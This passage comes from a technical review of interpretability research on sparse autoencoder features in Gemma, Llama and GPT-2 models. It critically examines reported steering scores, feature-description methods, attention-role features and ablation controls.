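AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Arad and colleagues tested features from two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B:

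| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (direction learned from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the selected features with AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own rerun, the improvement is a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, and the rest comes from differences in the instructions or the judge. They also report that the selected features reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, which matches a comparison with LoRA's score of 0.602. Compared with ReFT-r1, the figure would be 87%.

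The comparison is also uneven because selection drops concepts whose feature scores badly instead of finding better features for them. The SAE averages therefore cover the easier part of the benchmark, while the published averages for the other methods cover all of it. The result is still useful to someone who wants to know which features will work, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs can steer a model towards any given concept about as well as a supervised method. Asking the model in the prompt works about twice as well as either.

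### Descriptions based on output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried writing descriptions of features from three sources: activating texts, decoder lists, and a list they call TokenChange. To make the TokenChange list, they run the model on 32 random passages with the feature amplified, average the change in each token's logit over all positions, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest average change and the 20 with the lowest.

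For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, TokenChange didn't describe a feature's effect better than the plain decoder list, even though it includes the response of the later layers. When a judge matched descriptions to steered text, TokenChange scored 54.9% and the decoder list 56.5%, a difference within the margin of error. On feed-forward SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, TokenChange did somewhat better, at 53.1% against 48.2%.

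The difficulty of the judge's task depends on the steering strength. An arbitrary strength could have no visible effect for one feature and produce repetitive text for another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore chose each strength so that the next-token distribution shifted by a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.25 or 0.5. At a divergence of 1, a feature for purchasing made the model write "purchase" over and over.

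They also compared 100 pairs of descriptions by hand, one from activating texts and one from the decoder list, choosing features for which both descriptions had passed the automatic tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller account | 23% |
| The decoder list is broader | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

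One feature at layer 19 fires on political events and milestones, but its decoder list contains words for days, weeks and months. So even when we can accurately describe both what a feature fires on and what its decoder list contains, we often can't infer one from the other.

### Why they dropped the embedding side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested all four pairings of the encoder or decoder with the embedding or unembedding. They judged each pairing by whether sentences written from the resulting description activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. The decoder with the unembedding performed best, and they used it for every model, whether or not its embeddings were tied.

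The evidence for this choice is thin. The first comparison had 64 features from Llama 3.1 8B and 24 from GPT-2 small:

| Combination | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder and unembedding | 0.27 (0.17–0.39) | 0.29 (0.12–0.50) |
| Encoder and unembedding | 0.14 (0.06–0.25) | 0.25 (0.12–0.46) |
| Decoder and embedding | 0.20 (0.11–0.31) | 0.25 (0.08–0.46) |
| Encoder and embedding | 0.16 (0.08–0.27) | 0.21 (0.08–0.42) |

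The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, and all of them overlap. A second comparison kept only the decoder and used more features. The unembedding scored higher than the embedding, with 0.41 against 0.37 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.14 against 0.12 in Llama and 0.20 against 0.13 in GPT-2 small, but these intervals also overlap.

Gemma and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, so a difference between their input-embedding and output-embedding results can only come from how the final normalisation was handled or from chance in the generated descriptions and sentences. It isn't evidence that either matrix is more informative.

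The choice of matrix matters in Llama, but the averages there cover all 32 layers. Liu and Deng found coherent encoder lists only in the first third of Llama's layers, so the averages would mostly measure the encoder reading where it doesn't work. The comparison supports using the decoder list by default when a pipeline needs one reading for every feature, but it gives little reason to discard the encoder list in the early layers of an untied model.

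### Features that no token list describes

Some features have no natural description in tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give positional features as an example. A feature that fires on the first few tokens of a text may have a decoder list, but no word in the vocabulary means "near the start". Arad and colleagues found low input and output scores in the middle layers, which suggests that many features there serve intermediate steps.

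A list can also be unreadable because the reading method failed, and correcting for the layers in between may fix that. For one encoder vector at layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B, Lee and colleagues' corrected list included "measles", "pox", "polio" and "syphilis", and the feature fired on passages about vaccine safety and polio cases in India. It makes sense to try such a correction before concluding that a feature can't be described in tokens.

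For the remaining features, the experiment has to measure something other than a listed token's logit. If a feature seems to track position, a researcher can add unrelated text before the passage and check whether the activation stays with the words or with the position. If a feature's role is unknown, measuring the divergence between the full output distributions with and without it at least shows whether removing it affects the next-token prediction. Even if the divergence is small, the feature may still affect predictions at later positions through attention.

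### Features that direct or attract attention

Each attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can attend to. Each key's score is its dot product with the query divided by √d_head, where d_head is the number of coordinates in each vector. A softmax over the keys turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

Liu and Deng apply this calculation to decoder vectors. With W_Q and W_K for a head's query and key matrices in the next layer, feature i as a query and feature j as a key have the score

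s_ij = (Norm(d_i) W_Q) · (Norm(d_j) W_K) / √d_head

They compute this for all pairs of features in the dictionary, then apply the softmax over all possible keys. This leads to two definitions:

- A **query specialist** directs attention. In at least one head, its ten largest attention weights add up to more than 0.95.
- A **key hub** attracts attention. In at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it an average weight above 0.25.

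The shares of features that qualify depend heavily on these thresholds:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists, above 0.95 | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Query specialists, above 0.50 | 59.3% | 72.8% | 21.1% |
| Query specialists, above 0.25 | 69.0% | 79.7% | 28.8% |
| Key hubs, above 0.25 | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Key hubs, above 0.10 | 8.9% | 17.5% | 2.2% |
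| Key hubs, above 0.01 | 25.8% | 43.6% | 8.0% |

The order of the three models is the same in every row, and Liu and Deng report that the depth profiles also keep their shape. In both Gemma models, the counts rise and fall with a period of two layers. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate and its counts don't show this pattern, so the features evidently reflect how the model's attention works.

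The absolute shares are much less informative. The normalisation scales each decoder vector up to the size of a whole residual stream, but in a real run a feature supplies only part of the stream. If two features each supply 30% of the stream's length at their positions, their true score is about 9% of the calculated one. A lead of 10 over another key, which would give the leading key nearly all the attention, shrinks to 0.9, which gives it only about 2.5 times the other key's weight. The calculation also makes shares too small by dividing attention across the whole dictionary, when only a small fraction of its features are active in any text.

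Ablation therefore matters more here than the counts. Liu and Deng removed up to 100 features of each kind per layer and examined the head in which each had qualified most clearly. For query specialists, they measured the divergence between the attention weights at the firing position with and without the feature. For key hubs, they kept the rest of the prompt, because only later positions can attend to a hub, and measured the change in average attention from those positions to the hub.

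| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer conditions | 18 | 17 |
| Median effect | 0.010–0.246 | 0.0001–0.003 |
| Typical ratio to the control's effect | 43–2,161 | 9–37 |
| Larger effect than control | 93–100% of pairs | 88–98% of pairs |

The hub effects look small because they are averaged over many later positions, typically 50 to 80. A change of 0.002 at each of 60 positions adds up to 0.12 of one position's total attention. The ratios have the same weakness as the token test, because the controls match the tested feature in decoder length but not in activation. The measured head is also the one most favourable to the tested feature. The measurements show that these features affect attention, but how much more they affect it than other features do remains uncertain.

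In Gemma, features with coherent token lists tend to have lower attention scores than features without them, although the two groups overlap a great deal. In the first third of Llama's layers, features with coherent encoder lists can have higher scores than those without. Liu and Deng suggest that features can contribute to attention by passing on the identity of incoming tokens. A feature with a readable list may therefore still affect attention, and a feature with an unreadable list may mainly affect which positions the next layer attends to.

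### Phrases of several tokens

Some features have a readable token list but promote a token other than the top one. Arad and colleagues found examples among the few features with high input and output scores. Feature 6820 at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B fires on "contact", and nearly all of its top 20 tokens are forms of that word. When they amplified it, the model wrote "lenses", which is further down the list. A feature for "mission" made the model write "statement", and one for "long" produced "term". These features seem to fire on the first word of a phrase and promote the second.

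Testing the top token alone could miss such an effect. For a phrase of n tokens after a context c, the log-probability is a sum:

log P(w_1 … w_n | c) = Σ log P(w_k | c, w_1 … w_{k−1})

Suppose removing a feature leaves the probability of "contact" at 0.02 but lowers the probability of "lenses" after "contact" from 0.5 to 0.1. The phrase "contact lenses" becomes one-fifth as likely, even though the logit of "contact" doesn't change. The same calculation works for names and rare words that the tokenizer splits into several tokens. The ablation has to cover every position in the phrase, because the feature may fire only after the first token.

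### Concepts split across several features

Liu and Deng suggest that fewer features qualify for attention roles in Llama partly because its larger SAE splits a concept across several features. In their derivation, two features share a direction x, with decoder vectors αx and (1 − α)x. Each then has only a fraction of the attention score that a single feature for x would have.

Leaving out normalisation undermines the derivation. Normalising αx gives the same vector as normalising x, so the paper's actual method would give both halves the full score. Splitting a vector can lower the scores only if the parts point in different directions. In the toy model, (1, −0.5) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −0.5). The whole vector has "ice" and "frost" at the top of its list. The first part has "the" at the top, and the second lowers the scores of all four tokens. A reader would not expect from either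 list that the two features together promote words for cold.

Ablation has a related blind spot, because removing only one of several redundant features may change almost nothing. A weak result for one feature is therefore not enough to rule out that the model uses the concept. A researcher can look for other features that fire at the same position and have similar decoder vectors or token lists, then subtract all their contributions in a single run:

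x′ = x − Σ z_i d_i

The control should be a group with the same number of unrelated features, whose combined contribution has the same length. Otherwise the larger effect could come from removing more of the residual stream.
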